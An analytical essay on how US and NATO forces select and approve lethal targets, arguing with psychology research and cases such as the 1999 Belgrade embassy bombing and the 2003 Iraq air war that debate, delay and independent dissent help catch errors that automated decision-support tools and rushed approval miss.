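# Human judgement in lethal targeting: debate, delay and dissent as safeguards against automated decisions

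## How a target is chosen, checked and approved

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack and with which weapon. In the United States and its NATO allies, it is a staff procedure with numbered phases, lists and boards. Intelligence analysts, military lawyers, staff who study the danger to civilians, and the commander who has to approve a planned strike can all question it before it goes ahead. This takes time, and soldiers and scholars disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. Some argue that delay and debate catch mistakes and ensure that killing remains a considered act. Others answer that slow decisions also lead to deaths, and that software can check a target faster and more reliably than a committee. The disagreement has become more pressing now that armed forces use AI tools such as the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting and command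 software.

### The legal rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it, but US doctrine contains rules close to those below.

The first rule, distinction, forbids attacks aimed at civilians and civilian objects (Articles 51 and 52). A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on targeting, gives the example of a school or shop that enemy troops have occupied. The building becomes a lawful target but may stop being one when the troops leave, so a target file that was accurate when it was written can become wrong.

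The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, bars an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (treaty text quoted in Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The treaty gives no scale for comparing the harm with the advantage.

Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction since replaced, defines "feasible" as what is practicable given military considerations and the information reasonably available at the time. How much checking the law requires therefore depends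 partly on how much time there is.

### From first report to strike

Suppose an informant reports that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. There is a clinic across the road.

US doctrine divides what happens next into six phases, which staffs may run in parallel or revisit. Allies follow a similar cycle under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), although members attach reservations. The US reservation concerns how broadly NATO defines a target.

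The first phase comes before anyone is considering the warehouse or any other particular building. The joint force commander, who leads the air, land and sea units in the operation, sets objectives (here, stopping rocket fire on a port) and issues guidance on which targets come first, what counts as identifying a target, and who may validate and approve targets. Strategists, planners and intelligence analysts work on the objectives before the commander signs, so they can object to a whole class of target, which might spare a hundred buildings.

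In the second phase, an analyst nominates the warehouse. It gets an identification number and an electronic folder containing the intelligence, the legal notes and the reasoning that links the building to the objective. When the folder meets the command's standards, the warehouse moves to a list of candidate targets. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) highlights a warning, printed in bold type in the Pentagon's targeting manual, that carelessness at this stage can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

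Intelligence agencies outside the command, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, may then vet the target by checking whether the target folder correctly describes the building's function. The commander decides whether to request vetting, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff want it reserved for targets that are at high risk of being wrongly described or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. An agency can also point out what the attacker would lose by destroying the site, such as a source of intercepted calls. Under the doctrine, the agencies' answers clarify the risk but do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

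Validation has more force because a target that fails it stays off the joint target list. A board, or whoever holds the delegated power, checks that the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders limiting when and how a force may fire. Anyone who persuades the board can therefore stop the strike or attach a condition to it. If a condition is attached, the warehouse goes on a restricted list with a note such as "do not use cluster munitions".

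Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, a register of places that forces must not attack. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2015, the most sensitive category includes clinics and hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Homes, markets and most power stations are in a less sensitive category. In a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, which the alliance has since replaced, Germany insisted that a place can be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always violate the law.

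The no-strike list is unusual in allowing objections from outside the military. The State Department or a coalition partner can report a site, and a command may list it before verifying it if the site seems to be at risk. Only the regional commander or a delegate can remove a site, and they need evidence of military use. The list's weak point is its reliance on existing records. Staff build the core of the list by searching a database for category codes, so the search would miss a clinic that had been coded as a storehouse.

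The third phase is the choice of weapon. Specialists work out which munition and which aim point would destroy the rockets, and a trained analyst estimates what each option would do to the surroundings. This is the collateral damage estimate. It turns on five questions:

- Has anyone positively identified the target?
- Which protected people or objects lie within the weapon's reach?
- Would another weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
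- How many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
- Is that excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher level?

Under the 2015 instruction, the imagery used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. An objection at this stage usually changes how or when the strike happens. For example, a smaller bomb might be used to keep the clinic standing, or the attack might be delayed until the clinic closes.

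A former Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces between 2006 and 2016 writes in Lawfare's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* that the method behind the estimate is not designed to account for civilians who pass by unexpectedly or for secondary explosions. When the target is a warehouse full of rockets, those explosions may well be the main danger to the clinic.

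If the estimated harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Until 2018, US doctrine also included a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian deaths. The 2018 manual rules out deciding on casualty figures alone.

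The commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, can speak up at any of these points. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want one immediately available at every level of command to review both the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them. The role is advisory. The lawyer may be most effective when raising a point of procedure, as in the film scene that opens the Lawfare article. A commander is about to lose track of two suicide bombers while a girl stands outside their building, and the lawyer says that somebody more senior has to approve the strike.

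By the fourth phase the warehouse is competing with other targets. The air, land and sea commands nominate targets, staff merge the nominations into a draft list in order of priority, and a coordination board reviews it. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns here, especially if a long time has passed since validation. In principle, an objection has the most power at this stage because the commander can simply remove the warehouse. But the board is supposed to keep a broad view and stay out of tactical detail, so it may treat the warehouse as just one entry on a long list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also remind commanders that removing a single target can make the rest of a list ineffective, which is a reasonable military point but gives anyone who wants a target removed more to prove.

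In the fifth phase, a unit receives the order and plans the mission. Its planners should be able to see the reasoning behind the target, and can question it. For a planned target, the remaining steps mostly confirm earlier decisions by checking that the warehouse is still at the location given in the folder and that hitting it still serves the objective. The people running the mission can divert or cancel it if something has changed, and must do so if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target.

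In the sixth phase, assessment, staff judge the damage to the target and its surroundings and recommend whether to strike again. An objection at this stage comes too late to protect anyone from the first strike, but it can still prevent a second one and lead staff to correct the records used to compile the next target list.

### Targets found on the day

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, which the Lawfare author says can take weeks or months. Suppose instead that a drone crew sees men carrying rockets into it at noon and expects them to drive off by one o'clock. The warehouse is then a dynamic target, and the staff have minutes or hours to act. They follow a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which is one version of what the military calls the kill chain. For some targets, staff combine the two approaches, planning the attack in advance and then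 waiting for the target to appear.

The legal rules stay the same, and in principle so does the standard of care. A strike cell, the room that runs such attacks around the clock, contains most of the same specialists as a targeting board, including a lawyer. They still check the no-strike list and estimate the damage. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the target folder may contain less information, and note that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete most of the sequence with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Each specialist has less time to notice that something is wrong and less chance to ask anyone outside the room.

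The full procedure was not the usual one in recent American wars. The 2022 Lawfare article reported that the vast majority of US targeting over the previous 20 years had been dynamic. Official and independent reviews had found that fatal mistakes were more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. Haste may not explain the whole difference, because deliberate targets are often obvious military objects, such as bases and tanks, which are easier to get right. The article also relays an accusation by the *New York Times* that some special operations personnel mislabelled strikes as self-defence, which carries far fewer restrictions, to get around the targeting process. If that is true, some strikes did not receive the scrutiny that the rules required.

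### Software that advises and weapons that select

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision support system gathers, ranks or recommends, but a person decides whether to strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two partly by when they operate in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision support can enter at several phases, by filtering reports, forecasting enemy movements or recommending an action. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the warehouse can fire on it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system does no harm until a person acts on the output.

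By definition, a person approves every strike prepared with decision support. A system that attacked without that approval would be an autonomous weapon and would fall under other rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A reader can therefore infer very little from an approval about how carefully the person examined the strike. Even if software had flagged the warehouse, ranked it above 50 others and proposed the bomb, the approval page would look the same as it does in the account above. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a passive approver of the system's recommendations, which would begin to blur the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. Dorsey objects to the common assumption that errors in decision-support tools are harmless because a person will correct them.

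The US military has recognised for years that automation can lead to poor decisions. In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff class their targeting software as decision support and say it cannot replace human thinking. They give the example of a system that passes weather data straight to a user who does not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, which leads to a risky decision based on expired information.

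### Two meanings of friction

This delay and questioning is usually called friction. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death, used the word for everything that separates real war from war on paper. Fog hides the enemy, rain delays a battalion, or a tired soldier misunderstands an order. Each difficulty is small, but together they make simple things hard. Clausewitz saw friction as a condition that good commanders learn to overcome and that nobody would want more of.

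Friction here has a narrower meaning than in Clausewitz. It is the time, questioning and disagreement between proposing a target and striking it. It includes deliberation, when people together weigh the reasons for and against a strike while the outcome is still open, and dissent, when someone inside the process objects. A dropped network connection that delays the warehouse file by six hours is friction only in Clausewitz's sense, as is a form that five officers sign without reading. A step counts as scrutiny rather than inefficiency if it gives a person who might know better a real opportunity to change the result. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an idle delay that turns out to be useful because a new report arrives in the meantime, though no one designed it for that.

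Requiring the same check for every target could weaken scrutiny, even if the aim is to protect it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reject vetting every target because it would tie up the analysts needed for high-risk ones.

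## Why disagreement can catch errors that approval misses

A clinic wrongly recorded as a storehouse could pass most of the checks described so far, because the lawyer and the commander would both rely on a file that lists it as storage. Someone who knew the town could easily correct the error. The case for friction depends on whether the process includes such a person and what happens when they object.

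### The judgement that procedures hide

Kevin Baker made one version of this case in *Kill Chain*, an essay published in the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy in March 2026 and later revised for The Guardian. American forces had just struck a school in Minab, Iran, which a US intelligence database still listed as a military facility, and much of the commentary was about whether a language model had chosen the target. Baker thought the commentators should have asked what the military had done to the kill chain.

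Organisations write rules that sort the world into categories, and then the world changes. Someone inside the process therefore has to interpret the rules, notice exceptions and recognise when a category no longer fits the case.

An organisation cannot easily admit that it relies on its staff's judgement, because its authority comes from appearing to follow rules. If it conceded that results depend on the discretion of whoever is on shift, the rules would seem optional. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". People go on using their judgement but present it as following procedure. An analyst with a bad feeling about a building might ask for newer imagery and cite the rule on the age of images. Organisations also replace judgement with numbers where they can. Baker draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that they do this because numbers are easier to defend, whether or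 not they are more accurate.

Next, a reformer who wants a faster process abolishes the meeting where the hidden judgement takes place. Nobody has listed that judgement as part of the job, so the reformer sees only a 40-minute delay that nearly always ends in approval. Baker's example of this attitude is Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, who admires bee swarms because scouts pass on what they have found without weekly reports or presentations to senior leaders. Baker replies that meetings and reports gave people a chance to notice that a category no longer fitted. Without them, the organisation follows its written procedures exactly, even when its records are out of date.

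Baker's main evidence that this has happened comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises with Maven. Roughly 2,000 people worked on targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while 20 soldiers handled the same volume in the exercises. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which gives each soldier 72 seconds per decision if 20 divide the work. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) likewise describes AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that put speed first.

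Practice fell well short of the goal, however. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, US forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the Iran war, or about one every three minutes. That interval doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because staff work in parallel and may have prepared some files long before. With 20 people on duty at once, 500 targets a day would leave nearly an hour of one person's time for each.

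Other parts of the argument are open to doubt. Armed forces sometimes admit that they need judgement. The US Air Force called for "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist" in its 1998 targeting guide, which Baker quotes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that software cannot replace human thinking. The double bind may be a better description of what armed forces measure than of what they write in their manuals. Discretion can also favour striking, because if some special operations personnel did mislabel attacks as self-defence to avoid review, they too were interpreting the rules.

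Baker also writes that disagreement about targets stopped with Scarlet Dragon, but gives no record of what people argued about before or during the exercises. More people and more time are evidently not enough to prevent errors. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after several reviews, each of which relied on the one before.

### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose that staff propose 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. (These numbers are invented and are not an estimate of any army's error rate.) Three reviewers look at every file, and each catches 60% of the errors.

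If the reviewers err independently, each has a 0.4 chance of missing a wrong target. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or 0.064, so about 1.3 of the 20 wrong targets get through.

Now suppose that all three reviewers rely on the same database, and that 6 of the 20 errors cannot be detected by anyone who relies on it. Each reviewer still catches 12 errors, but all 12 come from the 14 that can be detected. Each reviewer therefore has a 1 in 7 chance of missing any one of those 14. Together, the three reviewers miss almost none of the 14, but they always miss the other 6.

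| Number of reviewers | Errors left if reviewers are independent | Errors left if 6 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

A commander who audited the reviewers one at a time would find the same 60% in both cases. The cases differ only in the errors that all the reviewers miss, which are the hardest to discover.

A fourth reviewer who uses the same database removes about 0.03 of an error on average. A less skilled reviewer might catch only 30% of errors but have a separate source, such as a contact at an aid agency in the town. If that source is equally likely to expose any of the remaining errors, this reviewer removes about 1.8 of them on average. Adding reviewers therefore helps little unless they have independent information, which can make even a mediocre reviewer far more useful than another good one using the same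 database.

Baker points out that analysts in an air war work from imagery, coordinates and databases, so a target file can stop matching the place it describes without anyone noticing. Independent information doesn't help if nobody has to consider it. In Operation Igloo White, during the Vietnam War, the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and used computers in Thailand to predict where supply convoys would be. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam, and daytime reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks. Air Force personnel explained the missing wrecks with an imaginary creature, the "Great Laotian Truck Eater". In Baker's account, nobody outside the system had the standing to challenge its figures.

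Extra reviewers also object to correct targets, which the table does not show. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of the 980 correct targets, and any objection halts a strike, they hold up about 140 valid strikes to stop about 19 wrong ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how quickly someone can resolve an objection and on what the enemy does in the meantime.

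### Facts that only one person knows

Reviewers who talk to each other might do better than the table suggests, because one can tell the others what they missed, but psychologists have tested this with discouraging results.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good facts and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral. In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 83% of those groups chose A.

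In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together, the four members still had all the information, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

Discussion didn't correct the false impression. Among students whose facts all favoured B, 61% preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. The discussion also left them remembering more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read.

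Probability is part of the explanation. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact only one of them knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already favour. On a targeting board, everyone has read the database entry, but perhaps only one analyst has seen children at the gate. That analyst has to raise it with colleagues who already lean towards approval.

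Obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) lists several that other researchers had tried, including telling members to collect all the facts before stating a preference, warning them that their information differed, and holding them accountable for the decision. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups whose members wanted the same outcome and had a financial incentive to choose correctly still chose the inferior option most of the time.

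Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave three-person groups the evidence in a criminal case. When each member held clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least two people knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers did best. A strike cell whose staff work together every day may therefore be better at bringing out a fact that only one member knows than a board of people who have just met, although close colleagues may also share more blind spots.

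Groups also seem to pool facts better when they think there is a right answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery, and only some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that widely known facts dominated less when the task looked like a problem to solve than a matter of judgement, but they doubt that real groups can do much to change the kind of task they face. Targeting may be a partial exception, because a board could settle questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a building is a school, before turning to those that don't, such as whether the harm would be excessive.

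### Sincere and assigned dissent

The most promising remedy is for people to disagree before the discussion starts, although the first test of it failed. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts among group members so that two leaned towards B and two towards C, hoping the conflict would bring out the case for A. Of the 17 such groups that reached a decision, only 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which everyone's facts favoured B. That difference could easily be due to chance.

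A later experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues (2002) looked more encouraging. Three-person groups choosing among three options found the best one 50% of the time when all three members began with different favourites, 5% of the time when one member disagreed with the other two, and never when all agreed. But if three members favour three different options, one of them must have started with the right answer, and that alone might explain the 50%.

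In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups four options, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong answer hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided found it significantly more often, even when no member had started with it, and more often still when somebody had. One dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Disagreement helped mainly because divided groups discussed the facts more intensively.

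The hiring experiment is good evidence that a mistaken objection can be useful. An officer who wrongly suspects that a warehouse is a mosque may prompt a colleague to mention the clinic sign in last week's photographs. But the experimenters had made sure that someone in the group knew the missing facts. If nobody on the targeting board knows about the clinic, a longer discussion will reveal it only if someone goes to look for more information as a result.

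The psychologist Irving Janis made a better-known argument for dissent in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy fiascos. Groupthink is an excessive desire for agreement within a group, and it seems to describe a board that approves targets with little scrutiny. The evidence for the idea is weaker than its fame suggests. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that groupthink research has relied mainly on ratings made in hindsight. Someone who knows a decision turned out badly, and believes that dissent leads to good decisions, may rate the group as more docile than it was.

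A commander might try to gain the benefits of disagreement by ordering someone to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this idea in two experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, behind partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured less than $150,000, on a scale that went above $525,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. Some participants read arguments for a high award from a person who appeared to believe them, while others read the same arguments from a person whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

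Participants who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment used a management problem and measured how many solutions people proposed and how good they were. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate really believed the assigned position, so the only difference from sincere dissent was that the experimenter had asked for it. Even so, only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with a role-player because they can't persuade someone who is acting to change position. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority gets its power from unanimity,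 so even one mistaken challenger frees other people to think for themselves.

Nemeth's account gives no effect sizes, and generating more ideas does not guarantee a correct decision. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite a large body of work with better results for assigned dissent, in which devil's advocates and similar techniques improved group decisions, but in those studies every member typically had the same information. In their own experiment, they distributed the facts among the members of three-person groups and had each member argue for every option in turn. These groups mentioned more facts than groups that talked freely, including more facts known to only one person. Yet their decisions did not improve significantly over four rounds of practice. An officer assigned to argue against a target file may help colleagues read it more critically and still not discover what is missing from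 it.

### Errors that everyone shares

Some errors come from bias rather than missing facts. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that make people readier for conflict: discounting an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was intentional, and gambling when facing a loss. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Whether a group had a leader or its members were equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push policy in a hawkish direction.

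This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a committee to be more restrained than a commander. A bias that all the members share is like the six errors that no reviewer could see. If everyone on a board assumes that men running towards a building must be fighters, discussion will probably make them surer of it. The finding also bears on one of Baker's favourable examples, a 2003 air operations centre where British officers slowed the pace of American strikes. Those officers worked under tighter rules of engagement, which may have mattered more than the mix of people in the room.

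But Kertzer and colleagues studied leanings in foreign-policy choices, and a target review also has to establish facts. Their results are a better guide to whether a board will accept a risky strike than to whether it will notice that a building recorded as a barracks is a school. New information can settle what the building is, even among people who are all inclined to attack.

Another objection is diffusion of responsibility. A reviewer who expects two more people to read the file may feel less responsible for it and so read it less carefully. In the earlier example, one careful reviewer who catches 60% of errors leaves 8 of the 20. Three independent reviewers also leave 8 if sharing the work makes each of them so lax that they catch only 26%. Nobody has shown that targeting staff slacken by that much, but the danger grows with each signature that a command adds for reassurance. Telling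 the whole group that it will answer for the outcome may not be enough to prevent this, since accountability did not bring out more private facts in the research that Greitemeyer and colleagues reviewed. Giving each person a particular fact to establish might work better, because nobody could then assume that a colleague had established it.

A narrower form of Baker's argument holds. Disagreement is likely to catch a wrong target if at least one reviewer has a source of information that the others lack, or has time to find one, and forms a view before learning that everyone else has approved. The reviewer must also mean the objection, and someone with the power to stop the strike must be willing to hear it. A two-minute call to the aid agency might meet all of these conditions, but a six-hour wait in which nobody looks at anything new meets none of them. If every member of a board is too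 eager to strike, restraint probably has to come from outside the discussion, through stricter rules of engagement or a decision at a higher level.

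## Past strikes that doubts stopped or failed to stop

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The officers who ordered the strike believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supplied the Yugoslav military. Several reviewers had approved the target, although an intelligence officer had been phoning colleagues to say its location looked wrong.

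### Belgrade, 1999

The CIA picked only one target in the 11-week campaign, the directorate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The agency usually advised on which kinds of target mattered, and it had no written procedure for nominating a building by itself. Its director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to a House committee in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

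The agency had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomber needs coordinates. In mid-April an officer tried to work them out from three maps, none of which marked the directorate or showed the embassy in the right place. The officer used a method that soldiers learn for land navigation, drawing lines from known points to see where they cross. It gives only an approximate position, and here it led to a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters. (Baker, in Artificial Bureaucracy, puts the distance at 440 metres.)

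Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near those coordinates. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Satellite images showed no flags or seals. American officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report mentioned the correct address in passing. But nobody had entered the address in the databases or consulted the people who knew it. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places nobody meant to attack got little attention.

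The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings, and nobody at any of them asked how the officer had found the building. The target folder therefore carried no warning about the location, and reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was correct. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the entry an analyst at the government's mapping agency had made in the database, a check Tenet called circular.

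The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, calls this circular reporting. According to Baker's account of Lindsay's work, each supporting document repeated the original error but looked like another confirmation of it. The commander of the campaign had also demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify almost any link to the Yugoslav government. The reviewers all had the same blind spot, so by the arithmetic of the previous section, adding more of them would have made hardly any difference.

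At the same hearing, deputy defence secretary Hamre (1999) testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what destroying it would achieve and how to limit the damage. They did not normally ask whether the location was correct. Hamre thought they would have asked if the target folder had included a description of how the analyst found the building, and he suggested adding one to future folders. This would take little effort and seems sensible, particularly for office buildings, which are much harder to recognise from the air than oil refineries.

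Hamre also told the committee that the system had worked for 99.9% of more than 900 targets, and that no other target had been misidentified in this way. That judgement was provisional, because the campaign had caused unintended damage 30 times and investigators did not yet know whether 14 of those cases were due to human error or mechanical failure.

### The officer who phoned Naples

The officer who doubted the location had heard about the nomination by chance, and it had nothing to do with the officer's normal work. A few years earlier, the officer had seen information that placed the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May, three days before the strike, the officer phoned the person responsible for the target at the task force headquarters in Naples, described the discrepancy and promised to try to resolve it. That evening the officer found information that tended to confirm the doubt,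 but left for two days of training without passing it on. The officer did not yet know that the building was on the list of targets to be bombed.

The officer came back on Friday afternoon and learned that the strike was planned for that night. The officer called Naples but could not reach the first contact, and a second person there said that the aircraft was already on its way. According to the CIA, recollections of this call differ. Staff in Europe thought the caller meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate, in which case it would still have been a lawful target. Baker, citing Lindsay's account, adds that someone specifically asked the caller about collateral damage and the caller could not point to any.

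The caller never suspected that the building was an embassy. Naples asked whether the strike would cause collateral damage, but the caller's point was that nobody knew what the bomb would hit. That doubt was enough to call into question the reassuring results of the search for protected sites and the estimate of civilian harm, because both started from the building's supposed identity and location.

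The New York Times reported that the CIA's inspector general found that the analyst's concerns went unheeded. This finding places more blame on the people the analyst told than Tenet's description of a misunderstanding does. In both accounts, only working-level staff discussed the doubt, and no senior manager who might have stopped the strike heard about it.

Most of this account comes from the US government, which dropped the bombs. Pickering gave China the official explanation in June 1999 (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*), and in that explanation the US admitted a long series of embarrassing failures. Chinese leaders rejected it and still seem to disbelieve it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”*. Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, also treats the bombing as an accident and blames uncoordinated handling of information in a tightly constrained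 operation.

### Iraq, 2003: British-led shifts

During the invasion of Iraq, officers from Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) led some shifts at the coalition's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, and Americans led others. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the US Air Force compared the two sets of shifts in a study of time-sensitive targeting, which deals with targets that cannot wait for the normal planning cycle of one to three days.

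According to Baker's summary of the findings, American leaders pressed ahead at full speed, while the British went back over the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Many times, the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too soon. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage. Fyfe attributed this to "more reserved, conservative personalities" and thought the effect on a sometimes chaotic operation was very positive.

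The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that slower leadership prevented accidents. Britain's tighter rules of engagement would have ruled out some risky strikes whoever was in charge. Nobody assigned officers to shifts at random, so the British may have had easier targets. Baker doesn't give the number of shifts or the record of the American-led ones, and serious incidents are rare enough for luck to matter a great deal. If, for illustration, one shift in 20 produced a serious incident regardless of who led it, a run of 20 British-led shifts would still have a 36% chance of having none (0.95²⁰).

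According to a summary of the study on Barnes & Noble's website, Fyfe had also been a senior duty officer in the centre under study, and relied largely on draft lessons and draft changes to doctrine. Fyfe therefore had a close view of events, but not an outsider's. A full comparison would also need to count the targets that escaped while British officers were thinking, and the harm those targets later did.

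All the shifts seem to have had the same basic check available. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an article by a military press officer at the centre, describes the time-sensitive targeting team estimating collateral damage before each strike. If Fyfe was right about the British-led shifts, they differed from the others in how their leaders used the estimate.

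Those leaders also had the authority to delay a strike. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that Britain approved every strike that used British forces or bases and had influenced American plans for specific targets several times. Britain had also given commanders in the region the power to attack time-sensitive targets quickly, so they could approve or refuse those strikes without waiting for London. A British shift leader who felt unsure could withhold approval while somebody checked, whereas the officer who phoned Naples had to persuade a stranger to recall a bomber.

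### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the invasion of Iraq, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. None of them killed the person it was aimed at. Garlasco moved to Human Rights Watch two weeks after the invasion and later visited the crater from one of the strikes.

Baker argues that the targeting cycle moved too fast for anyone to discover that the 50 buildings it hit were the wrong ones. Speed is probably only part of the explanation. A leader on the run may stay in a house for an hour, so a slower process could have hit even more empty buildings. The information was also poor. Heinloo, in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, attributes significant civilian casualties to overconfident intelligence about where Iraqi leaders were. Human Rights Watch found that American forces had located some of them by intercepting satellite phones,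 whose coordinates were accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,000 square metres, which can include dozens of homes in a city.

An analyst could have raised that objection without knowing anything about a particular house, because it applied to every strike that relied on such a phone. It would have taken no extra time on the night of the attack, but someone had to ask beforehand whether the method could pick out one building. Nobody asked that question at the CIA's three meetings either. Repeated failures might have prompted it, but only if staff learned quickly who had been in the buildings.

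### Patriot and Vincennes: opposite errors with machines

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the classification and fired in self-defence.

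The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had focused on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the fullest available picture of nearby aircraft. The board also judged that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been risky, because a real missile would have hit them.

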